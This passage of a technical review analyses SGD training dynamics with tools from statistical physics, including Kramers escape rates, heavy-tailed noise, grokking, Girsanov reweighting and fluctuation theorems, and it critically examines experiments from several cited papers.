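To test the formula, Azizian and colleagues ran SGD on this function 500 times for each of several learning rates. Each run started near the middle minimum, used Gaussian noise with σ = 50, and ended within 0.01 of the global minimum. At this noise level the predicted exponent is about 0.004/η, so the barriers matter only for learning rates of a few thousandths or less.

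The logarithm of the convergence time should be linear in 1/η. A line fitted freely to the data had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the theoretical slope had an R² of 0.97. If both fits used the same points and left the intercept free, these values imply that the slopes differ by between 10% and 17%. A difference of that size is unsurprising, because the theory leaves out the prefactor, which changes the apparent slope if it varies with η. The distribution of convergence times also had two peaks, which roughly matched the runs that converged directly and those that visited the trap.

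This is good evidence that the trap determines the convergence time. However, the noise was Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, so the non-Gaussian Lagrangian remains untested here, and a problem with two parameters and five critical points is much simpler than a neural network.

### Neural networks

For other noise, the 2025 paper bounds E by the depth of the minima that a run has to leave, divided by a lower bound on the noise variance. If every local minimum is global, E is zero from every starting point and the mean convergence time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. The paper cites results that, under certain conditions, this holds for some networks with a hidden layer at least as wide as the number of training examples. With layer widths on the order of the square root of that number, non-global minima can exist but can be made arbitrarily shallow.

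Those are also the networks for which the noise assumptions are hardest to satisfy. Azizian and colleagues give regularised training on a finite dataset as an example that satisfies them. But the noise covariance can be invertible only if there are more examples than parameters, and a network whose hidden layer has one unit per example has more parameters than examples. If such a network fits every example exactly, the noise also vanishes at the global minimum, a case that Azizian and colleagues leave to future work.

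Hirsch and Willhalm (2024), in *Large Deviations of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, let the number of neurons and the number of updates go to infinity together, instead of fixing the size of the network. The learning rate is one over the number of neurons. Their large deviation principle concerns the distribution of all the neurons' weight trajectories, and the cost again contains a relative entropy between the data a run draws and the data it should typically draw. They note that the resulting minimisation has no closed-form solution, and they regard an extension to several hidden layers as far off.

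## Escape from minima: predictions and measurements

The least action needed to leave a minimum determines how likely a single attempt is to succeed, and this determines the waiting time. Berglund (2011) sketches the argument in *Kramers' law*. A long run can be divided into stretches of equal length. After a failed climb, the trajectory slides back to the minimum, so the stretches act as nearly independent attempts. Each succeeds with a probability of about exp(−Φ/η), where Φ is the quasi-potential at the exit where it is lowest, so the mean waiting time grows as exp(Φ/η). The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so an average over 100 escapes has a standard error of 10% of the mean.

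With constant noise C = σ²I, the exponent is 2ΔL/(ησ²), where ΔL is the height of the lowest saddle above the minimum.

### The Kramers prefactor

Kramers' law supplies the factor in front of the exponential. With one parameter, a minimum at a and a barrier top at b, the mean time to reach the next minimum is

E[τ] ≈ 2π / √(L″(a)|L″(b)|) · exp(2ΔL/(ησ²))

Escape takes longer when the loss is flatter at the minimum or at the top of the barrier. In a flat minimum, the training run spreads over a wider region and so spends less time near the exit. On a flat barrier top, it moves back and forth for longer and often returns to the minimum.

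The double well L = (θ² − 1)²/4 has curvature 2 at its minima, curvature −1 at the top and a barrier of ¼. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponent in Kramers' law is 5 and the predicted escape time is 659 units of training time. The exact integral gives 730. Halving the learning rate raises the exponent to 10 and makes the escape time about 150 times longer.

With several parameters the law becomes

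E[τ] ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) √(|det H_b| / det H_a) · exp(2ΔL/(ησ²))

where H_a and H_b are the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, and λ₁ is the one negative curvature at the saddle. A direction across the escape path contributes a factor √(h_b/h_a), the root of its curvature at the saddle over its curvature at the minimum. A broad pass therefore shortens the wait. If the saddle is four times flatter than the minimum in each of 20 directions, the wait is a million times shorter. This factor does not contain η, so it moves the line on a plot of log escape time against 1/η up or down without changing its slope.

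Berglund notes that a full proof of the prefactor came only in 2004. The formula breaks down if a curvature is zero, and networks have many curvatures close to zero. Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula*, prove an upper bound on the transition time that covers flat minima and saddles. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the formula to drifts that are not gradients.

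### How much sharpness matters

With constant isotropic noise, the sharpness of a minimum affects only the prefactor. Noise proportional to the curvature, C = H/B, brings it into the exponent. In a quadratic valley the quasi-potential is then B times the squared distance from the minimum, so the cheapest exit at a height ΔL lies along the steepest direction, at a squared distance of 2ΔL/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. The logarithm of the mean escape time is therefore

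2BΔL / (ηλ_max)

Ibayashi and Imaizumi make the same assumptions about the loss and the noise but obtain √λ_max instead of λ_max, with an error term that vanishes when all the curvatures are equal. The square root seems to come from their definition of the action, which contains C^(−1/2) where the Freidlin-Wentzell action has C⁻¹. For a valley with one parameter and a curvature of 100, their exponent is ten times too large.

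The test of the formula used a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained with a squared loss on features of medieval manuscripts. Full-batch training for 1,000 epochs found a minimum. SGD was then started there 100 times, and the exit time was the number of steps it took to leave a neighbourhood of the minimum. Replacing L(θ) with L(√α θ) varied the sharpness by multiplying every curvature by α. The exit time depended exponentially on λ_max^(−1/2), but in a control with isotropic noise it did not depend on sharpness.

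This supports the idea that minibatch noise makes sharp minima easier to leave, but it does not support the λ^(−1/2) dependence. Over a fourfold range of sharpness, λ^(−1/2) and λ^(−1) have a correlation of 0.996, so a good linear fit to one is also a good fit to the other. The test's construction points to λ^(−1). In the variable √α θ, the run is ordinary SGD on the original loss with learning rate αη. If the edge of the neighbourhood stays at the same loss, the exit time depends on α and η only through their product, so if its logarithm is proportional to 1/η, it must also be proportional to 1/α.

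They varied the depth by multiplying the loss by a constant. In plain SGD this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant, so it is not an independent test of the barrier height.

### Noise that grows with the loss

Both formulas hold the noise constant on the way up. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, argue that with a squared loss it grows during the climb. In linear regression, averaging the squared prediction errors gave C ≈ 2LH for batches of one. The same approximation works for a network if the losses of the examples are uncorrelated with the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output on one example. Near a minimum the average of these matrices is approximately the Hessian H, which gives

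C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H/B

A change of clock makes this noise constant. Let the new time s advance at the rate ds = L(θ)dt, so it runs faster where the loss is high. The drift −∇L dt becomes −(∇L/L)ds, which is −∇log L ds. The noise covariance ηC dt becomes (2ηH/B)ds, and the factor L cancels. In the new time the run therefore obeys

dθ = −∇log L ds + √(2ηH/B) dW

This is ordinary noisy descent on the logarithm of the loss. Along an escape direction with curvature h, the temperature is ηh/B. The barrier is log(L_b/L_a), where L_a and L_b are the losses at the minimum and the saddle. The escape time therefore grows as

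exp((B/(ηh)) log(L_b/L_a)) = (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηh))

Azizian and colleagues found the same logarithm in the quasi-potential for noise of this kind. Including the prefactor changes the power to B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2, where n is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. The power depends on n because log L has curvature h/L, so fluctuations across the path are wider at the saddle by a factor of √(L_b/L_a) in each direction.

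According to the formula, escape from a minimum with lower loss takes longer for the same barrier. For example, suppose two minima have losses of 0.01 and 0.11, each with a barrier of 0.01, and B/(ηh) = 20 and n = 2. The escape time is proportional to 2²⁰, or about a million, for the first and 1.09²⁰, or about 6, for the second. If the barrier is small compared with L_a, then log(L_b/L_a) is close to ΔL/L_a, and the formula agrees with the result for constant noise of the strength found at the minimum.

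The escape time is a power law in the ratio of the losses, although Huang and Deng describe it as a power law in the learning rate. Because η is in the exponent, the log of the escape time is still linear in B/η, apart from the prefactor. An earlier paper, *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), also derived a power-law escape time, but Mori and colleagues note that it did not connect the noise strength to the loss.

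### Tests of the power law

Mori and colleagues measured the noise while training a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the noise strength was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on.

Barrier crossings are hard to detect in a network, so the experiments measured how long a run took to exceed a chosen loss. For linear regression with B = 1 and η = 0.1, the predicted powers are 10.5, 8.5 and 6 for n = 1, 5 and 10 parameters. Averages over 100 runs agreed with these predictions. This confirms the effect of n, which the constant-noise formulas lack, but the loss in this test is quadratic and has no saddle.

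The neural network in the test had ten hidden units and was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled even or odd. Its loss settled at about 0.035. Training was then restarted from that point with B = 10 and several learning rates. The time for the loss to exceed a multiple of 0.035 was again a power of that multiple, and the exponents matched the formula with h = 95.6 and n = 9.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since n could be estimated only as about 10 and the value 9 was chosen because it fitted. Changing n by 1 changes the predicted power by 0.5, and that power is only 7.0 at η = 0.01. At the same learning rate, ηh is 0.96, so for constant noise the SDE would underestimate the variance of SGD by a factor of nearly 2. The close agreement with a continuous-time formula may therefore be partly luck.

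A later version by Mori and colleagues, from 2022, tests a different consequence. In n directions, the long-run density under this noise falls off so slowly that its total is infinite unless

n < 2(B/(ηh) + 1)

so a minimum becomes unstable above a critical learning rate. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters at two noise levels, then set B = 8 and slowly raised η until the loss jumped. Stronger noise had found a minimum with a largest curvature of 8.5 and n ≈ 20, and weaker noise one with 18.4 and n ≈ 28. The formula puts the critical rates at 0.10 and 0.033, relatively close to the observed jumps. Gradient descent without noise would stay stable up to 2/h, which is 0.23 and 0.11, so this test does separate the effect of noise from ordinary instability. It also supports the claim that stronger noise selects flatter minima with fewer curved directions.

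### Escape by a single jump

With the noise considered so far, a run escapes through many moderate pushes in the same direction. If the noise has a heavy tail, one push can be enough. Suppose the probability of noise larger than x falls as (s/x)^α, with α below 2, which makes the variance infinite. A jump over a distance w requires noise larger than w/η, which happens about once in (w/(ηs))^α updates. This estimate doesn't include the barrier height because the run never visits the points in between. Huang and Deng accordingly describe the width of a basin, rather than its depth, as the main influence on the escape time.

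The table compares the predictions for a batch size of one in a valley with curvature 1 and a loss of 0.1 at the minimum and 0.2 at the exit. The constant noise has variance 0.2, the value that Mori and colleagues' formula gives at the minimum. The last row uses α = 1.5 and s = w. The numbers don't include prefactors.

| Noise | Escape time grows as | η = 0.05 | η = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)) | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
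| Proportional to the loss | (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηh)) | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Heavy-tailed | (w/(ηs))^α | 89 | 253 |

*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) applies the mechanism in a training method that multiplies minibatch noise by a heavy-tailed random number and truncates the result. In its experiments, the method found flatter, wider minima that generalised better.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary minibatch noise has such tails. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) cites several reports since 2019 that a Gaussian describes gradient noise poorly, and adopts a class of distributions between the Gaussian and those with infinite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* argues that the variance is finite and that the apparent heavy tails come from batches too small for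 the central limit theorem to take effect. In its tests on two image classifiers, more weights passed a normality test as the batch size grew. However, the test counted weights whose noise was always zero as Gaussian, which inflated the share that passed.

For language models, the evidence of non-Gaussian noise is stronger. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found tails heavier than Gaussian at randomly chosen weights of a small GPT model. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated α in a model with 287 million parameters and found it near 2, the Gaussian value, in the attention matrices and between 1.18 and 1.27 in the feed-forward down-projection matrices. But these estimates pool the coordinates of a matrix, and a jump requires a heavy tail across minibatches. If some weights have much noisier gradients than others, the pooled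 values can look heavy-tailed even when the noise at each weight is Gaussian.

With a finite dataset, the gradient noise has finite variance at any fixed θ. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) proves the stronger result that if a moment of order between 1 and 2 stays bounded throughout training, so does the variance. This limits the jump theory but doesn't rule it out in practice. A run can jump a distance w only if some minibatch has a gradient larger than about w/η. As η goes to zero, no minibatch has a gradient that large, and the exponential law applies again. At a practical learning rate, a few extreme examples might still carry a run out of a narrow valley.

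Gaussian noise can produce heavy tails in the parameters, so these tails are not evidence that the noise is heavy-tailed. In Mori and colleagues' model, the noise is Gaussian but grows with the loss, which makes the long-run density of θ a power of the loss. Huang and Deng also cite work that attributes heavy-tailed gradients in language models to word frequencies, which follow a power law.

### A trapped network and delayed generalisation

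Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how long networks take to escape from a known minimum. Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after the training error has levelled off. They propose that the network stays in a poor minimum during this delay, until noise pushes it out.

The networks have three layers of weights, 170 parameters and no nonlinear activation. The data contain two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. A penalty β on the squared weights controls how many features the network keeps. Training at β = 0.361 leaves only the stronger one, and lowering β to 0.32 then traps the network in that state. With η = 0.08 and B = 64, trapped networks took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second feature, compared with about 10 for randomly initialised networks.

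The main test used a batch size of B = 64 and five learning rates η from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The log of the escape time was linear in B/η, with R² = 0.991. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but the barrier calculated from the loss was only 0.003.

Much of the good fit could arise without a barrier, because they measured time in epochs, and barrier-free motion also takes more epochs at a lower learning rate, in proportion to 1/η. This scaling alone gives R² = 0.91 at their five learning rates. The higher observed value of 0.991 is consistent with a barrier, but it does not identify the kind of noise, because Mori and colleagues' formula also gives a log escape time that is nearly linear in B/η. They kept B fixed, so the experiment did not test how escape time depends on batch size.

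Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the fiftyfold gap between the two barriers to entropy, arguing that the saddle is much broader than the minimum in the other 169 directions and that this raises the effective barrier. This explanation conflicts with Kramers' law in two ways. The curvatures are in the prefactor, so they change the intercept of the fitted line but not its slope, and the barrier of 0.15 comes from the slope. A broad saddle also shortens the escape time, so the correction has the opposite sign to the one they claim. The paper's version of Kramers' law has the right sign, but the sign flips in the definition of the effective barrier.

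Part of the gap comes from the calculated barrier. For a feature of strength 0.8, let λ be the strength the network has learned. The paper's formula for the loss is

(λ − 0.8)²/2 + (3β/2)λ^(2/3)

At β = 0.32, this formula has a saddle at λ = 0.093 and a minimum at λ = 0.343. The paper places the saddle at 0.41, where the slope is not zero. The barrier from λ = 0 is 0.028, which reduces the gap from a factor of 50 to about 5. The loss at the 0.343 minimum is also 0.020 higher than in the trap, so this minimum is not the global one, and falling back into the trap requires a climb of only 0.009. The two-feature state has the lower loss only when β is below 0.295.

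The remaining factor of 5 could come from the temperature, because the slope of the line gives only the ratio of the barrier to the noise strength. To extract the barrier, Ersoy and Wiesner estimated the noise from the trace of the gradient covariance, but they do not report the value. The trace adds up the noise in all directions, whereas the escape depends on the noise along the escape path. If they used the whole trace, and it is five times the variance along the path, the fitted barrier becomes 0.03, which removes the discrepancy. If the noise were equal in all 170 directions, the trace would overestimate it by a factor of 170. Without knowing the temperature scale, we cannot tell whether the measured barrier of 0.15 agrees with the landscape.

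A separate experiment reproduced the usual grokking curve, in which the test error stays high for about 1,500 epochs and then drops. It used 25 training examples and a stated batch size of 64. Unless batches repeat examples, each one contains the whole training set, so there is no minibatch noise. The penalty was only 0.0025, for which the formula gives a barrier of about 10⁻⁸. A slow, noise-free departure from a nearly flat region would explain this delay just as well.

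### Hopping between valleys, then freezing

In ordinary training, the local loss landscape changes as the loss falls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this change in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At chosen times they copied the network and continued training the copy with the full dataset, which removed the noise and let the copy settle into the valley it was in. Copies made later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. To judge whether two copies had reached the same solution, they compared which test images each one got wrong. Copies made after a certain time, called the freezing time, all made nearly the same mistakes.

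They repeated this 20 times for each combination of learning rate η (0.002 to 0.1) and batch size B (10 to 500). The freezing time, in units of training time, increased with η/B. Stronger noise also led to flatter and more widely scattered solutions, although test accuracy hardly changed on this easy task. In most settings, freezing had occurred by the time the network reached perfect training accuracy.

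Their explanation uses Kramers rates in a model with two valleys of equal depth but different curvature. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the effective temperature is lower in the flatter valley. If the exponent for leaving the sharp valley is 3, the exponent for a valley half as curved is 6, and leaving it takes about 20 times as long. As training continues, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises. Both changes increase the exponents until crossings stop. Stronger noise delays this, giving runs more time to end up in the flatter valley. Simulations of the model reproduced the trends in freezing time and flatness.

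The network experiment shows that runs can change which minimum they end in, but not that they cross a barrier to do so. Early in training, when the loss is still high, a small sideways push can move a run from one minimum's basin of attraction to another's while its loss keeps falling. Yang and colleagues did not measure the loss along individual hops or compare hopping times with Kramers' law, so the barrier crossings are shown only in the model.

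### Are there barriers to cross?

Large networks may have few of the barriers that escape theory requires. Huang and Deng review evidence that solutions from separate runs usually lie in one connected region. The straight line between two solutions often passes through high loss, but a curved path with low loss connects them. After reordering the interchangeable neurons, researchers have even found straight lines with almost no barrier. Researchers have also proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear activations, the parameters with a loss below any given level form a connected set, so these networks cannot have a closed basin above the global minimum.

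Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, show that training can be slow without barriers. They study tree tensor networks, which extend linear networks by letting layers multiply their inputs. These networks can represent parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd), a function that gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps. When the network can represent the target exactly, every non-optimal point has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Training is slowed by degenerate saddles, where the loss is extremely flat. For parity with n inputs, the loss near one such saddle falls no faster than the distance from it to the power n/2.

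The waiting time at a saddle depends on the noise differently from the time to cross a barrier. If the loss falls as −xᵐ along one direction, with m above 2, noise must carry the run to where the slope dominates, which takes a time of order (ησ²)^(2/m − 1). At ησ² = 0.01 this is about 10 for m = 4 and 63 for m = 20. Crossing a barrier of height 0.1 at the same noise level would take a time of order exp(20), or 5 × 10⁸. With many parameters, finding the descending direction can take far longer, but that delay depends on the geometry of the loss surface rather than on the height of a barrier.

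SGD may not find a low path even when one exists. Furman and colleagues note that some nonlinear networks have bad local minima, and the connectedness proof requires extreme width. Even so, the measurements give little sign that barrier crossing is a large part of ordinary training. Ibayashi and Imaizumi timed exits from a neighbourhood, Mori and colleagues timed rises in the loss, and Yang and colleagues recorded changes of destination. Ersoy and Wiesner built the clearest trap, but it depends on the weight penalty. Without the penalty, a deep linear network with squared loss has no suboptimal local minima, so the state with one feature becomes a saddle.

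## Comparing path weights: reversed runs and reweighted ensembles

The ratio of two path weights is easier to handle than either weight alone. If the noise is the same for both, the diverging normalising factors cancel. The ratio also stays finite for the rough paths that training runs take, even though those paths have infinite action.

### One run under two losses

Suppose a recorded run θ₀, …, θ_N could have come from training on either of two losses, L₁ or L₂, with the same constant Gaussian noise. Let eₖ = θₖ₊₁ − θₖ + η∇L₁(θₖ) be the departure of a step from gradient descent on L₁, and let gₖ = ∇L₂(θₖ) − ∇L₁(θₖ). The departure from gradient descent on L₂ is then eₖ + ηgₖ. Subtracting one exponent from the other gives

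log(P₂/P₁) = −Σₖ [eₖ·gₖ/(ησ²) + |gₖ|²/(2σ²)]

This is the discrete form of Girsanov's theorem. *Dynamical reweighting for estimation of fluctuation formulas* (2025) derives the same weight for Langevin dynamics. Computing the weight requires only the recorded points and the two gradients at those points.

In the one-parameter example, let L₁ = θ²/2 and L₂ = (θ − 2)²/2, with η = 0.1 and σ = 1. The losses have minima at 0 and 2, and gₖ is always −2.

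| Path | Exponent under L₁ | Exponent under L₂ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1, 1.1, 1.21 | −4.42 | −0.02 | 4.40 |

The first path is 55 times as probable under L₁ as under L₂, and the second is 81 times as probable under L₂ as under L₁.

If the noise strengths differ, the ratio has no useful limit as the time steps shrink, because the path's roughness is enough to tell which noise strength produced it. *A review of Girsanov Reweighting and of Square Root Approximation* (2022) adds that the two sets of possible paths must overlap. This can fail for Langevin dynamics with momentum, where noise acts directly only on the velocity. *Girsanov reweighting for simulations of underdamped Langevin dynamics. Theory* (Kieninger, Ghysbrecht and Keller, 2023) shows that whether the ratio exists in this case depends on the update rule.

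In principle, the ratio can also predict the results of training on L₂ from runs on L₁, by multiplying each run's result by its P₂/P₁ and averaging. But the variance of the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the example it is about 3,000 after two steps and 2 × 10¹⁷ after ten, so a few runs dominate the average. If the minimum of L₂ is at 0.1 instead of 2, the variance is only 0.1 after ten steps but reaches 22,000 after a thousand. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) reduces the problem in molecular simulations by reweighting only the short successful transitions, not the long waits between them. For a full training run, the ratio is a poor way to predict training on another loss, though it is good evidence of which loss produced the run.

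### A run and its reverse

The second comparison keeps the loss fixed and reverses the order of the points. With constant isotropic noise, only the endpoint term of the action changes sign, so for a path from θ to θ′

P(path | θ) / P(reversed path | θ′) = exp(−2[L(θ′) − L(θ)]/(ησ²))

In the example with L = θ²/2, any path from 0 to 1 is exp(−10) times as probable as its reverse, regardless of its duration or route.

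The equilibrium distribution follows directly. Multiply the weight of each path by exp(−2L/(ησ²)) at its starting point. The path and its reverse then have equal weights. Summing over all paths of duration t gives

exp(−2L(θ)/(ησ²)) p(θ′, t | θ) = exp(−2L(θ′)/(ησ²)) p(θ, t | θ′)

This property is detailed balance. Integrating both sides over θ shows that the Gibbs (or Boltzmann) distribution does not change with time. Once runs have settled into it, every sequence of parameter values is as common as its reverse. Early training is far from this state. At η = 0.1 and σ = 1, a descent that lowers the loss by 0.5 is 22,000 times as probable as its reverse.

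Finite steps change the ratio slightly. For a Gaussian SGD step δ from θ to θ′, the exact log-ratio is

−δ·[∇L(θ) + ∇L(θ′)]/(ησ²) + [|∇L(θ′)|² − |∇L(θ)|²]/(2σ²)

The second term depends only on the endpoints. The first term approximates the change in loss by averaging the gradients at the two ends of the step, which is exact for a quadratic loss. SGD with constant isotropic Gaussian noise therefore satisfies detailed balance in a quadratic valley, although at a slightly different temperature. Where the curvature changes, a small dependence on the path remains.

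### Circulation around a minimum

Chernyak, Chertkov and Jarzynski, in *Path-integral analysis of fluctuation theorems for general Langevin processes*, derive the ratio for any invertible noise covariance. For the SDE of SGD, their result becomes

log ratio = −(2/η) ∫ C⁻¹[∇L + (η/2)∇·C]·dθ

where ∇·C is the vector of the divergences of the rows of C, and the integral uses the midpoint convention. The normalising factors cancel even if C varies, because a path and its reverse share the same midpoints. If the vector that multiplies dθ is the gradient of some function, the ratio depends only on the endpoints and the long-run state is an equilibrium. With one parameter this is always true. With several parameters and anisotropic noise it generally isn't.

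For example, let L = (x² + y²)/2 − xy/2 with noise of variance 1 in x and ¼ in y, and η = 0.1. A counterclockwise loop that encloses an area of 0.1 is then exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as the same loop clockwise. With isotropic noise, both directions would be equally probable because a closed loop begins and ends at the same loss. Here the noise mostly moves x, and y follows with a delay because the loss couples them, so the runs circulate counterclockwise even though their density around the minimum stays constant over time.

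Physicists measure this one-way motion by the entropy production. In a steady state, it is the logarithm of the ratio of a path's probability to that of its reverse. In the example, it averages 0.28 per unit of training time, whatever the learning rate. If the noise in y shrinks to 0.01, the average rises to 12, and it grows without limit as that noise approaches zero.

Anisotropic noise does not always cause circulation. Near a minimum with Hessian H and constant noise covariance C, the circulation vanishes whenever CH = HC, meaning C and H share a set of eigenvectors. Noise covariance proportional to the Hessian, a common approximation for squared loss, satisfies this condition no matter how unequal the curvatures are.

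### The integral fluctuation theorem

Let p₀ be the density of starting points and p₁ any normalised density of end points. For a path from θ to θ′, define

R = log [p₀(θ) P(path | θ) / (p₁(θ′) P(reversed path | θ′))]

To average exp(−R), multiply it by the probability of each path and add up. The numerator in R cancels the probability of the path, so what remains is the sum of the probabilities of all the reversed paths:

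⟨exp(−R)⟩ = 1

This is the integral fluctuation theorem. Since the exponential is convex, the average of R cannot be negative. This corresponds to the second law of thermodynamics. Individual runs can have negative R, but the probability that R is below −a is at most exp(−a).

Seifert, in *Entropy production along a stochastic trajectory and an integral fluctuation theorem*, takes p₁ to be the actual density of runs at the final time. R is then the total entropy production, and the theorem holds for any starting distribution and any duration. A stronger relation holds in a steady state with constant loss and noise settings, where a value of −R is exp(−R) times as likely as a value of R. Earlier derivations for stochastic dynamics had established this relation only for very long times.

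For a physical particle, part of R is heat that flows into the surrounding fluid. SGD has no such fluid, so its entropy production measures irreversibility, not the energy a computer uses. Huang and Deng suggest an analogy with Landauer's principle, which says that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, but they note that making the analogy quantitative for practical training is an open problem.

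### Tests on SGD

Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, tested these relations on two small networks. The first had seven parameters and fitted a curve to 200 points. The second was a linear classifier with 490 weights, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. After training reached a steady state, they cut the continuing runs into pieces of one to three updates and computed each piece's entropy production. The average of exp(−R) was within 0.02% of 1 for the curve-fitting network and within 2% for MNIST. In the curve-fitting network, the relative frequencies of R and −R also agreed with the stronger theorem within the error bars.

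They calculated R from a Gaussian model of fluctuations around the minimum, with a constant Hessian and noise covariance, rather than measuring the probabilities of paths and reversed paths directly. The theorem is an identity within that model, so the test shows that the model describes short stretches of SGD well. Longer stretches are harder to test because R grows with length, and rare stretches with negative R then dominate the average.

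The circulation is more direct evidence that SGD is out of equilibrium. Adhikari and colleagues measured the net area each run swept out in the plane of every pair of parameters over 10⁷ to 10⁸ updates. The results closely matched the predictions for both networks.

They also argue that SGD is out of equilibrium whenever its noise covariance is not proportional to the identity. This is too strong, because noise whose covariance shares the Hessian's eigenvectors produces no currents near a minimum. Their own "earthquake" model is a counterexample. It computes the full gradient at a randomly displaced point, which makes the noise covariance proportional to H². Runs then spread out most in the steepest directions, as they do under SGD, but there are no currents, so a wide spread in steep directions is not evidence of currents.

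*Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (2023) measured forward and reverse transition probabilities for an SGD-like algorithm on discrete problems. Their ratio depended on more than the energy difference, so the algorithm violated detailed balance, but it behaved almost as if detailed balance held.

### Independent batches and shuffled epochs

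Adhikari and colleagues drew each minibatch independently when they tested the fluctuation theorems. They also trained the networks with shuffled data, so that each example appeared exactly once per epoch. In that case, only the changes from one epoch to the next form a Markov process.

With shuffling, most of the minibatch noise cancels by the end of each epoch. If θ stayed fixed during an epoch, the minibatch errors would sum to exactly zero. Some noise remains because the gradients change as θ moves, by an amount that depends on the curvature. With n batches per epoch, the formula of Adhikari and colleagues implies that shuffling multiplies the long-run variance along a direction of curvature h by about (ηnh)²/12, provided ηnh is small and n is large. At ηnh = 0.035, this factor is about 10⁻⁴. In both networks, shuffling reduced the variances by about four orders of magnitude.

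The circulation persisted. In the curve-fitting network, the centre of the distribution also moved away from the loss minimum, as the theory predicted, because shuffling changes the effective loss by a term of order η.

Adhikari and colleagues used the weaker noise from shuffled batches to improve a Bayesian form of Langevin training. In this method, the weights should settle into a chosen equilibrium distribution, but minibatch noise distorts it. In an example with a known answer, the shuffled version approached the correct distribution orders of magnitude faster as the learning rate decreased.

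### Steps that no minibatch can undo

In the Gaussian model any step can be reversed, but with a finite dataset, usually no minibatch exactly reverses a given step. For example, with coin-flip noise, σ = 1, L = θ²/2 and η = 0.1, a run can step from 0.5 to 0.55, but from there it can go only to 0.595 or 0.395. The reverse step has probability zero, so R is infinite.

*Work, heat and entropy production along quantum trajectories* (2018) gives the corrected theorem for such cases. The average of exp(−R) is 1 − λ, where λ is the total probability of the reversed paths whose forward versions are impossible. If no step has a possible reverse, λ is 1 and the theorem gives no information about typical values of R.

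In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) make the ratio finite by adding Gaussian noise of variance ω² to each update. For a gradient step on one loss, the average log-ratio is then about 2η²|∇L|²/ω². They multiply by ω², let ω go to zero, and get 8η times (η/4)|∇L|², the term that finite steps add to the loss. For minibatches, they do the same calculation with each minibatch's gradient and average the results. They conclude that training favours trajectories with low entropy production.

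A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η|∇L|², and the endpoint formula for noise of variance ω² converts this drop into the same log-ratio. Langevin dynamics with a reversible equilibrium also has this term, so the match does not show that finite steps cause the irreversibility.

In their SGD runs, this measure agreed at small learning rates with three others, which they derived from discretisation error, a change of time scale and a forward step followed by a backward one. The agreement checks their expansion in η but not the fluctuation theorem. In a separate experiment with a two-layer transformer, a higher learning rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas in a perceptron it made them fluctuate more. The transformer result fits a preference for small gradients, but they didn't measure the probability of any path in that experiment.

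### Reweighting a random walk by its loss

SGD itself is a reweighted random walk. For the SDE with constant isotropic noise, the Girsanov ratio between training and a walk with the same noise but no gradient is

exp(−[L(θ′) − L(θ)]/(ησ²) − (1/η)∫U dt)

where U is the effective potential, |∇L|²/(2σ²) − (η/2)ΔL. Mair, Rose and Garrahan (2023), in *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, replace this factor with a simpler one that contains only the loss. A sequence of τ parameter settings has the weight

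exp(−Σₖ |θₖ₊₁ − θₖ|²/(2a²)) exp(−s Σₖ L(θₖ))

The number a is the typical step of the walk in each parameter, and s controls how strongly the weight favours low loss. The weight also includes a distribution for the first point.

If the distribution of the first point is flat, a sequence and its reverse have the same weight, so unlike in an ordinary training run, the last network is no better trained than the first. All τ networks form an ensemble that predicts by average or majority vote. Training repeatedly alters the whole sequence until it is a typical sample from the reweighted distribution.

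With τ = 1, the weight is the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1/s. If a is very large, the τ networks are independent samples from that distribution. If a is very small, all the networks are nearly identical and behave as one network at the lower temperature 1/(sτ).

For two one-parameter networks with L = θ²/2 and s = 10, the average loss per network is 0.05 if they are independent and 0.026 if a = 0.1. But doubling s for a single network would reduce the loss about as much, to 0.025, so the lower loss is not in itself an advantage of the ensemble. Mair and colleagues argue for trajectories on the grounds that cooling a single system directly often converges slowly, and that controlling s and a together helps avoid this in models of glasses.

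### Transition path sampling

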